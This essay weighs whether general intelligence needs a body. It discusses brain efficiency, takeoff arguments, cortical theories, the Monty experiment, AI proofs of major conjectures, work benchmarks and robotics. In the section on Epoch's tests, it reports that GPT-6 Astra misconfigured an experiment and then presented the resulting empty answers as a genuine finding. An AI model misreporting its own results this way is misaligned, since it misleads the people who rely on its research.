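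Cannell's own numbers support this reply. He estimates that a brain-sized AI on the chips of 2021 would use about 1 kilowatt, a hundred times as much as a brain, and that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware would cost $5,000 to $20,000. For an AI that could do the work of a programmer, $2,000 is a small expense. Cannell accepts that energy probably won't hold back the first human-level AIs, but he thinks it would limit how many could run, because the world can't quickly build more power stations and chip factories.

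The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in the comments on Cannell's essay. He argued that new chips take too long to design and make to contribute much to a takeoff that lasts days or months, so a sudden improvement would have to come from better code, more training or more of the existing chips. Yudkowsky also expects better algorithms to matter more than better hardware. Cannell's argument is therefore strongest against a fast takeoff driven by better hardware, which neither Byrnes nor Yudkowsky predicts.

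He makes a separate argument about software in his 2023 post. He points out that programmers usually learn to exploit a new games console within a few years, while evolution has had half a billion years to explore neural networks. He concludes that an undiscovered method thousands of times better is unlikely.

### Energy, data and algorithms

"Efficient" can mean that a brain needs little energy, learns from little data, or uses algorithms that need few operations, and the evidence is different for each meaning.

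Brains are much more energy-efficient than today's computers and probably not very far from the limit of what is physically practical, so machines have little room to surpass them in this respect.

Brains also seem to need less data than AI, at least for language. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words by the age of 64, and that language models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many to match human performance. He thinks this is partly because people learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things, while a language model has to infer it from text.

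He claims that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned Go from roughly 40,000 games, about as many as a human professional plays. This seems to be an arithmetic error. He counts 100,000 rounds of training with 4,000 board positions each, which makes 400 million positions, not the 4 million he gives. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games. In his 2023 post, he agrees that AlphaZero played far more Go than any person could. So most of the room to learn from less data is in machines, not brains. Engineers could improve AI a great deal by discovering how people learn so much from so little, but they would be catching up with the brain.

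We know least about algorithms, which matter most for a takeoff. The mathematician John von Neumann was much more productive than most scientists, with a brain that wasn't visibly larger, so the average brain can't be doing the best possible thinking for its size. Yudkowsky also gives the example of a chess program that plays far better than Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, on a computer that performs 2.8 billion operations a second. Cannell's figure for the brain is over 30,000 times higher. But Cannell makes the good point that most of a brain is no use for chess, because chess is such a small world. The example shows that a machine can be much more efficient than a person at one task, as pocket calculators already did.

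Cannell's evidence that the brain's algorithms are near the best possible comes mostly from vision. Artificial networks that learn from natural images develop features like those in the visual cortex, so evolution and engineering seem to have converged on the same solution. But both may have found the same good method and missed a better one. Another comment on his essay describes a hypothetical way of recognising images that takes 1,000 steps in a row. At 100 steps a second, an animal would need ten seconds to recognise a predator this way, so evolution could not have used the method even if it needed few operations in total. The brain's algorithms could therefore be the best for slow neurons without being the best for fast chips.

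So the brain's algorithms could probably be improved, but nobody knows whether by a factor of two or a million. The fourth step of the argument is likely to be true, if only because engineers can build a machine larger and faster than a brain and pay for the electricity. The fifth step depends on how quickly engineers, or their AI systems, can find better algorithms.

### How much would dropping the motor functions save?

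We can put a rough upper limit on the part of the slack that comes from controlling a body. If only the cortex matters for intelligence, engineers can drop the rest of the brain. The cortex has 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so this would reduce the number of neurons by a factor of about 5.4.

We can judge whether that is a lot by comparing it with how fast AI is already improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It used three families of models to estimate how much capability rises with training computation, then attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, ordinary progress delivers a 5.4-fold saving in ln 5.4 / ln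 6 ≈ 0.94 years, or about eleven months.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which family of models they used, and their central estimate was nine when they defined the best models differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about three. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates, one of them based on the cost of running models instead of training them, and gets about 2.5.

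| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to match a 5.4-fold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 22 months |
| Older estimate | 3 times | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 times | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative | 9 times | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50 times | 5 months |

In most respects the example favours the argument from slack. It treats everything outside the cortex as useless for thinking, although the cerebellum seems to take part in some of it. It also counts neurons instead of synapses. The cerebellum has only about 3% to 10% of the synapses in the cerebellum and cortex combined, so leaving it out reduces the synapse count by a factor of 1.03 to 1.11. At sixfold yearly progress, that equals between six days and just over three weeks of progress. Language models have no cerebellum, so engineers already have whatever gain comes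 from leaving it out.

Engineers might also increase the saving by dropping parts of the cortex, but removing the visual cortex, about 30% of the total, would add only two or three months, and people use it to solve visual puzzles. The saving could also be larger because the computation needed for training can rise with the square of a network's size, as a larger network needs both more data and more computation for each piece of data. Squaring 5.4 gives about 29, which is still less than two years of progress at the sixfold rate.

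Engineers might get a leap in intelligence like the one from chimpanzees to humans by spending the saving on a cortex 5.4 times as large, since that factor is more than the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and ours. Yudkowsky's view that most of that leap came from better algorithms counts against this. And if a factor of five were enough, developers could get one by buying five times as many chips, or by waiting about a year. There would then be a good case for a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't depend on the brain's motor functions.

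The saving also happens only once, whereas a takeoff needs continuing gains. Tadepalli models an intelligence explosion in which AI progress speeds itself up while the number of chips and researchers stays fixed. In his model, the research that AI does with each unit of computing is *cA*^*η*, where *A* is the level of AI technology and *c* is a constant. Dropping the motor functions would multiply *c* by at most 5.4. Whether an explosion happens depends on *η*, on how quickly AI learns to do new research tasks, and on how fast new ideas get harder to find, but not on *c*. The saving could therefore make an explosion happen sooner, but it couldn't cause one.

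## Could a brain-like machine leave out the motor functions?

A brain-like machine could leave out the muscles, but the brain may have no separate motor program to remove. The 5.4-fold saving calculated above assumed that engineers could keep the part that thinks and drop the rest. If the same machinery learns both to move and to reason, they would probably still have to build all of it for a machine that only reasons.

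The answer matters most for brain-like AGI, Steven Byrnes's term for a future general AI that, unlike a language model, would learn and make decisions by the brain's principles.

### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that mammals are intelligent because their cortex repeats one general-purpose unit, the cortical column. A column is a group of neurons about 0.3 to 0.6 mm across that spans all the layers of the cortex. In sensory areas, all the neurons in a column respond to the same small patch of skin or retina.

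Mountcastle's idea leads to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, that every region of the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm. A region's function would then depend mostly on its connections. A region that receives signals from the eyes learns to process vision, and one that sends signals to the spinal cord learns to control the limbs.

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) defends the hypothesis partly on anatomical grounds. Some areas of the cortex have three layers and others have six, with a fairly smooth range of forms in between. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms couldn't blend into each other this way, because a program halfway between one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles would be useless. Intermediate forms make more sense if they are variations on a single algorithm. He also points out that transformers, the type of neural network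 behind language models, can learn to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot. That shows one algorithm can learn very different skills, but not that the cortex works this way.

Human brains also reassign regions. In a lawyer known as EG, the right side of the brain took over language, and in people born without arms, the arm area of the motor cortex controls other parts of the body. But these functions moved only to a neighbouring region or to the opposite side of the brain, which could happen even if distant regions ran different algorithms.

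Byrnes accepts that areas of the cortex differ in the number and thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their wiring, and he cites a map with 180 distinguishable areas. In the motor cortex, for example, layer 4, a main input layer elsewhere, is so thin that anatomists long described it as missing. He compares these differences to the settings of a single algorithm, such as how fast it learns. The comparison is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone says in advance which differences would be too large. His more precise version is that a scientist who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all the others, but nobody understands any area that well yet.

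Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution gave the mind specialised innate modules. If the cortex contains a module for movement, engineers could leave it out and build a simpler machine.

If the cortex runs the same algorithm throughout, developers who left out the motor cortex would save some computing power but would still have to discover how that algorithm works. The algorithm might run well without muscles, though it might still need something to control.

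### The parts that learn and the parts that steer

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is the main input region of the basal ganglia. He estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume, the cerebellum about 10%, and the whole subsystem more than 90%. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones.

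He thinks the learning part "learns from scratch", meaning its signals are no more useful to a newborn animal than random ones. It becomes useful only by learning, like an artificial neural network that starts with random parameters. The learning rules and the overall wiring plan are still innate.

If he is right, people learn most of their motor control. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs at all, and gains control gradually during the first year and beyond. This kind of claim is hard to check, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers can't easily tell which part of an infant's brain produces a movement.

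Byrnes also argues that the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, probably can't specify every connection of the cerebellum's tens of billions of granule cells. If the connections are partly random, the cells that receive the granule cells' signals have to learn what those signals mean. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a structure that may work like the cerebellum.

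But some motor programs are innate, and these are in the steering part. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, and it connects directly to another that makes them run away. Vomiting and goosebumps are other examples. A machine without a body can omit all of these. They take up little of the brain, so omitting them would mainly reduce the research needed, because nobody would have to work out how the brainstem produces them.

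Byrnes (2026) compares species in *Two subsystems* to argue that intelligence needs a large learning part of the brain. The cortex and striatum make up most of the telencephalon, which takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. A frog can swim, jump and catch flies, so basic movement doesn't seem to need a large learning part. The comparison doesn't show how much of the human learning part is for more skilled movement.

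Engineers couldn't drop all of the steering part, because it supplies the rewards that the learning part learns from. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would probably need innate curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to things like human speech. It might also need some of the signals that organise the learning part.

He thinks a brain-like machine could do without hunger, pain, fear of spiders and the social instincts. His evidence is strongest for the social instincts, since some sociopaths lack many of them but can still make and carry out elaborate plans. He has no comparable evidence for hunger and pain. Christov-Moore and colleagues would probably want to keep some version of hunger and pain, because they think the danger of damage and death pushes an agent towards general intelligence.

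### Selecting movements and thoughts

The basal ganglia are harder to classify. Textbooks often list them among the motor structures because people with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells that supply the basal ganglia with the chemical dopamine, have trouble starting to move. In the standard account, the basal ganglia hold back the actions the cortex might take, then release one. Dopamine makes the animal more likely to repeat choices that turn out better than expected.

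The basal ganglia also form loops with the prefrontal cortex. These loops may select thoughts in much the same way that others select movements. For example, they may determine whether someone trying to remember a phone number keeps repeating it or turns to something else. Many people with Parkinson's disease have difficulty switching between mental tasks, which suggests that the basal ganglia may play this role, but the disease affects other parts of the brain too.

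*NeuroAI and Beyond* gives the basal ganglia a similarly broad role. It describes them as the basis of a system for automatic, practised skills. In its account, this system works with the hippocampus, the basis of conscious memory, to produce expertise in language and other kinds of thought. The paper covers this only briefly and doesn't report an experiment.

Byrnes suspects that a single learning algorithm runs throughout the striatum, as he thinks one does in the cortex. He suspects this because the striatum develops from a single structure in the embryo and seems to contain the same characteristic type of neuron throughout. He could find no literature on "striatal uniformity", so this is more speculative than cortical uniformity. If he is right, an engineer who left out the basal ganglia because they seemed to be for motor control would also remove a mechanism for choosing what to think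 about next.

### Learning by moving a sensor

Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of the research company Numenta, also believes in a common cortical algorithm, but he puts movement at the centre of it. In his Thousand Brains Theory, each cortical column learns its own models of whole objects by keeping track of where its sensor is. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, use the example of a fingertip exploring an object such as a mug:

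1. The column receives a feature, such as a curved edge.
2. It stores the feature together with the finger's location on the mug.
3. When the finger moves, the column uses the direction and distance of the movement to update the location.
4. It stores the next feature at the new location, and gradually builds up a three-dimensional model of the mug.

Without the third step, the column would have a list of features but no record of how they are arranged, and the same list might also describe a bowl.

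Hawkins and colleagues also report that, as far as anyone knows, every column in the cortex sends output to motor areas outside the cortex. Columns in the visual cortex, for instance, send signals to a part of the brainstem that moves the eyes. If so, removing the motor cortex would still leave the motor output of all the other columns.

That is a good reason to doubt that engineers could separate sensing from moving in a copy of the cortex. It is weaker evidence that thinking depends on movement, because a connection can exist without being important for every task. The theory also doesn't explain how the brain chooses when thousands of columns signal different movements, because Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave out the connections from the cortex to the striatum.

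The theory doesn't require muscles either. A column needs information about how its viewpoint has changed, but it doesn't have to cause the change. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people watching someone else play a first-person video game can tell from the changing picture how the character is moving, even though they aren't controlling it.

### An experiment with simulated movement

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) outlined a plan to build AI on these principles. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested the first implementation, named Monty after Mountcastle. Monty's task was to learn 77 simulated household objects, including mugs, cutlery and boxes.

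Monty sensed only a small patch of an object at a time. During learning, the researchers told it which object it was looking at and which way round the object was, and they showed it each object in 14 orientations. It updated its location on the object like this:

new location = old location + R⁻¹ × (new position − old position)

The two positions are those of the patches Monty has just sensed, measured from a fixed point outside the object. R is the object's rotation, and R⁻¹ reverses it, so Monty can recognise a movement towards a mug's handle even when the mug is upside down.

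To recognise an object, Monty kept a score for each combination of object, orientation and location it might be looking at. It raised or lowered the scores after each new observation. In the main test, its sensor turned in place like an eye and gave these results:

| Test | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations seen during learning | 98.6% | 0° |
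| The same, with errors added to the sensor data | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and sensor errors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty clearly learned the shapes of the objects, because it still identified most of them when colour was no help. It also learned from little data, reaching 88% accuracy in a separate test after eight views of each object, or about 600 views in all.

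Leadholm and colleagues also tested whether it helps to choose movements intelligently. They used a sensor that followed the object's surface like a finger, and sometimes let Monty jump to the place that would best distinguish the two most likely objects. If those were a mug and a soup can, for example, it would check where the handle should be. This raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. With 77 objects in five new orientations each, the gain in accuracy is about three more correct answers out of 385. The finger-like sensor already did well by following edges and curves, which left little room for improvement.

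Having more sensors reduced the need to move. When several copies of Monty's learning unit sensed different patches and compared their guesses, they needed far fewer steps than a single copy and were about as accurate. At least in recognition, movement partly makes up for sensing only a small area at a time.

Monty's motor control was also very basic. The program could move its sensor directly to any coordinates, so it had no joints to coordinate and no balance to keep. When its learning units produced different destinations, it chose the one with the highest confidence. It selected movements but did hardly any of the timing and correction that make up the rest of motor control. The experiment supports the idea that a system can learn well by moving a viewpoint, and gives no reason to think the viewpoint needs a physical body.

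Leadholm and colleagues say the theory applies to all concepts, including those of mathematics and society. For example, a mathematician might "move" from one equation to another by applying a rule. An experiment with mugs and forks can't establish whether people think about mathematics this way. If they do, the movement involved is already virtual.

### Could software supply what a body provides?

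Byrnes describes his position on embodiment as "somewhere in the middle". In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says future AGIs will need some action space, such as the ability to call up a particular book and open it at a particular passage. He thinks they won't need a whole body, and cites the writer Christopher Nolan. If some aspect of having a body does matter, he expects programmers could "easily" add it, for instance by giving the AGI a virtual body or simulated hormones.

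He doesn't estimate how much computation this would take. Simulating signals from the body should take little. Monty's equation shows that tracking a sensor requires little computation, and adding a delay between a command and its effect is trivial. A simulated hormone could be a single number that makes the whole system more cautious or quicker to learn. Pain could be a penalty for damage, if all that matters is its effect on learning.

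Knowing which signals to add might be much harder. *NeuroAI and Beyond* recommends including the effects of dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine, which adjust the activity of many circuits at once. A programmer can quickly add a variable called "serotonin", but working out what it should do could take years of research. If a machine without a body failed to become intelligent, its designers might not know which signal was missing.

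Simulating a realistic physical world would take far more computation, because the simulator would have to calculate how a sponge gives when squeezed, how cloth folds and when a wet glass slips. Monty avoided these problems because its objects stood alone and kept still while it observed them. A machine that will later use real tools might need such detail, and errors in the simulation could become errors in its skills. A crude simulation of touch may be enough for reasoning, because children with type 1 SMA did well on Raven's matrices despite having handled very little. Those children did see the real world, but a machine could get much of that visual experience from video.

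Other people may be the hardest part of a childhood to simulate. The parents in Zappa's study understood their children's signals and acted on them. To do the same, a simulated parent would need much of the intelligence that the machine is supposed to acquire. Language models can now fill this role to some extent, and real people could fill it better, but only at human speed.

Byrnes is probably right that software can supply the signals a body sends to the brain. His claim that it can do so "easily" is less convincing if the software has to supply a whole childhood of signals, though it isn't clear that a machine would need a childhood.

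### Muscles, motor regions and action selection

Leaving out the brain's motor functions could mean removing the muscles, the motor regions or action selection. The evidence from SMA strongly suggests that a brain-like machine could do without muscles, and neither Hawkins's theory nor Byrnes's requires them.

Some motor regions would be easier to remove than others. A machine without a body has no use for the brainstem's circuits for vomiting or running away. Byrnes also considers the cerebellum optional for AGI, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without one. The motor cortex contains areas linked to planning, so removing all of it could impair planning as well as movement. If Hawkins is right that every column has a motor output, removing motor functions completely would mean redesigning the column.

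Action selection is the one motor function that a brain-like machine probably needs. Solving a long problem means choosing which fact to look up, which approach to try and when to give up on it, and a machine has to make these choices even if it never moves anything. It also needs some reason to prefer one choice to another. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves forever. A system without action selection could still learn to predict what it observes, and might know a great deal, but a person or another program would have to choose each step for it.

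## What can AI systems without bodies do, and where do they fail?

If intelligence needs a body, today's language models should stay well below human level at some kinds of thinking, however much data and computing power they get. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved two famous conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades, yet the best models still did worse than a research group's own staff at everyday office tasks. Such failures are evidence that intelligence needs a body only if the lack of a body causes them, and most seem to have other causes.

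### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never far wrong.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The maintainers of Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct the next day,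 in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four further checks on university computers, none of which found an error. His checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

Alpöge supplied the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the real situation that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

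He gives one technical example of Claude's contribution. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials long ago, and Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler proof. His proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at 3, which can be found by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so it was hard to see how to adapt the proof to ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to a number *X*, Claude suggested a chain √*X* links long, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this one-line suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

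His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a related result, to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. Claude did much of the thinking, but the work also involved an expert who knew which ideas to combine.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture probably needed less guidance. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about networks in which every point needs a label from a fixed list. Each link has a rule under which the label at one end determines the label allowed at the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, a computer can find one easily by labelling one point and following the links. Khot conjectured that once a few rules have to be broken, it is NP-hard even to tell a network where almost all the rules can hold together from one where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as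 hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. Suppose, for example, that we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

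OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with 371 other results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost at $100 to $1,000.

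Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. People still chose the problems. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check how many hints the other prompts contained.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for many years. Her husband quotes her first reactions to the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said it introduces a completely new and bizarre code, built by a "crazy recursive construction", and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, because it mentions earlier work without explaining why that work applies.

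### Mathematics as a test of embodiment

Pothos and Widdows list embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's greatest achievements, and they attribute chatbots' limitations to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. One achievement they give as an example is a complex scientific theory. A system without a body has produced much the same kind of thing, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

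Some people seem to use their bodies in abstract thought. Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that the elements of his thinking were visual and sometimes muscular. The new proofs show that a system can reach equally deep results without muscles, though muscular feelings may still help the people who have them.

*What General Intelligence Requires* objects that higher benchmark scores aren't evidence that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence. This objection is reasonable for tests whose questions resemble a model's training data. It applies less to the two conjectures, because neither had an existing proof for a model to imitate.

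But mathematics is the subject where we would least expect a body to matter. Turing listed it among the fields suited to a machine with almost no body. Someone who believes only that bodily experience helps with some concepts can accept both proofs and still expect AI systems without bodies to struggle in subjects closer to everyday life.

Lean also gives a program some of the feedback a child gets from handling objects, because its checker rejects any faulty step. This can supply the non-physical grounding that Ma and Narayanan describe. Much of the world doesn't give such clear feedback, so success in mathematics may be better evidence of the value of reliable feedback than of general intelligence.

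### Freelance projects and office work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test that uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and works alone. People then judge whether the result is at least as good as what a professional delivered for the same project.

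In 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the company's new model. On 240 projects, that would be an increase from 6 successes to about 99 in thirteen months. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. It held them to the same requirements as a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

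In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

That result sounds worse than it is. A model that meets 82% of a task's requirements still fails, just as an employee's report might need revision because of one serious mistake. Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them, so models will always seem to fail nearly everything on the test. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

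Models that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot yet do this work reliably, even though Epoch's staff do it at a computer.

### Does a missing body explain the failures?

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is good evidence that most of the earlier failures had nothing to do with bodies. Developers improved the models without giving them bodies, and about two-fifths of the failures disappeared. To argue that the remaining 58.7% of projects need a body, a defender of embodiment would have to show that those projects have something physical in common.

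The reasons for failure also don't suggest that AI systems fail because they lack bodies. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of the failures in the original Remote Labor Index tests involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. People don't rely on motor skills to avoid mistakes such as handing over half of a video.

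Epoch reports that when GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models can do. Wolpert's tickling experiments illustrate that the brain normally separates the effects of a person's own movements from outside events. GPT-6 Astra failed to make a similar distinction between the effects of its own settings and facts about the models it was testing. But it could have found the mistake without a body, by raising the text limit and running the experiment again.

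A chart made by Fable 5.1 is a better candidate for a failure related to lacking a body. Epoch gave the model many examples of its style, but the model crammed in too much information, whereas a human designer made a clean, simple chart. A designer can judge a chart by looking at it, with eyes that tire and a memory that holds only a few things at once. Moshkovitz's complaint about the unreadable proof may be related, since the proof was also hard on a human reader. But the model lacks the experience of being a reader rather than of moving, since a person paralysed since birth could still see that a chart was cluttered.

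Epoch also found that, in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and failed to pick out the most important findings. They preferred their own work to better work by people. Most human researchers have these faults to some degree, so having a body does not prevent them.

A more likely explanation is that developers can train models most easily on tasks with a clear test of success. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgment. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams considers whether AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof, and nobody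 can repeat the wedding many times to compare plans.

We could separate the two explanations by comparing tasks that are equally easy to check. If the lack of a body matters, models should do worse at designing a comfortable chair than at designing a database, even after similar amounts of training and feedback. The Remote Labor Index includes enough design work for a rough comparison.

### Words for movement

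The way that people and models rate words provides clearer evidence that models without bodies lack something. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues published a comparison of about 4,400 words in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used two existing collections of human ratings and asked language models to rate the same words on the same scales. The scales fell into three groups:

- **Non-sensorimotor:** for example, how pleasant or how familiar the thing is.
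- **Sensory:** how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body.
- **Motor:** how much people experience it by moving the mouth, head, torso, hands and arms, or feet and legs.

The models' ratings matched human ratings best on the non-sensorimotor scales, less well on the sensory scales and least well on the motor scales. Models also trained on images came closer to the human ratings on scales related to vision, but most of the difference on the motor scales remained.

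We would expect roughly this pattern if text conveys some kinds of experience much better than others. People rarely write down what their legs do on a staircase, because readers already know.

However, the study used models from the time of GPT-4, and ratings measure only part of a model's knowledge. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate "ladder" with their feet and still explain how to climb a ladder safely. The research on colours and directions that Chalmers cites also suggests that text conveys at least some of the relations between physical concepts.

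The improvement from images also suggests that models could gain the missing knowledge from more kinds of data. Recordings of forces, joint angles and touch might improve motor ratings, as images improved visual ones. The recordings would have to come from someone's body, but a model wouldn't need a body to learn from them.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, seems backwards because people find logic hard and picking up a cup easy.

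He explained it by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. Abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it. We notice the effort of reasoning, but picking up a cup seems simple because the brain does the difficult work unconsciously. Engineers find sensing and movement harder to reproduce than reasoning because evolution has refined them far more.

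In 2026 the contrast is even sharper, since AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen. This contrast is a problem for the developmental claim. If reasoning had to be built on motor control, machines should have learned to handle cups before proving theorems.

How long ago a skill evolved only partly explains how hard it is for computers. Vision is very old, yet computers became good at recognising objects in photographs in the 2010s, long before they could write a sensible essay. They could learn to do this because people had put millions of labelled photographs online. People later supplied trillions of words of text, but nobody has recorded nearly as much data about how hard fingers press. A shortage of data therefore explains some of the difficulty machines have with using hands.

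Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. If a proof step fails, a program can restore the previous version and try another step, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't restore it. Moravec was probably right that moving well is harder than it looks, but today's gap between robots and theorem provers depends on data and feedback as well as evolution.

### Robots that learned language first

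Engineers now often build robots by extending a model that already understands images and language. An early example was RT-2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. It worked like this:

1. The developers started with a model that had learned from text and images on the web.
2. They wrote each movement of a robot arm as a short string of numbers, which gave the change in the hand's position and angle and how far to close the gripper.
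3. They trained the model on web data together with recordings of robots, so that it learned to respond to a camera image and an instruction with one of these strings.
4. The robot made the movement, took another picture, and repeated the process.

RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which relied mainly on robot data. When asked for an extinct animal, it could pick out a toy dinosaur because it combined the meaning of "extinct", learned from the web, with grasping skills learned from robots.

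*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes two more recent approaches. In one, the model also predicts what will happen after a movement, so the robot can choose an action by its likely result. In the other, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made skills, such as finding an object or closing a gripper. The second approach lets a robot benefit from recent progress in coding, but the robot can grip only as well as the skill the program calls.

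The survey ranks robots by how much help they need from people:

| Level | What the robot does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a person's movements | Control every movement |
| 1 | Performs single skills, such as grasping | Choose the skills and their order |
| 2 | Completes one fixed task in a controlled setting | Watch constantly, ready to take over |
| 3 | Follows spoken or written instructions through several steps, with some variation | Step in when the robot asks |
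| 4 | Completes long tasks and recovers from routine failures | Set goals and handle exceptions from a distance |
| 5 | Works almost anywhere, including on new kinds of task | State goals and preferences |

The best general-purpose robots are at level 3. The survey found no evidence that any robot has worked at level 4, unattended and for a sustained period, across a broad range of tasks.

Small errors are a major obstacle because they accumulate. A robot that learns by copying people is trained mostly on examples in which things go well. If it moves a cup slightly too far, it enters a situation that the examples don't cover, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Even if each step succeeded 99% of the time and errors never affected later steps, a task of 100 steps would succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An older training method called DAgger reduces the problem by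 letting the robot make mistakes and asking an expert what it should have done at each step.

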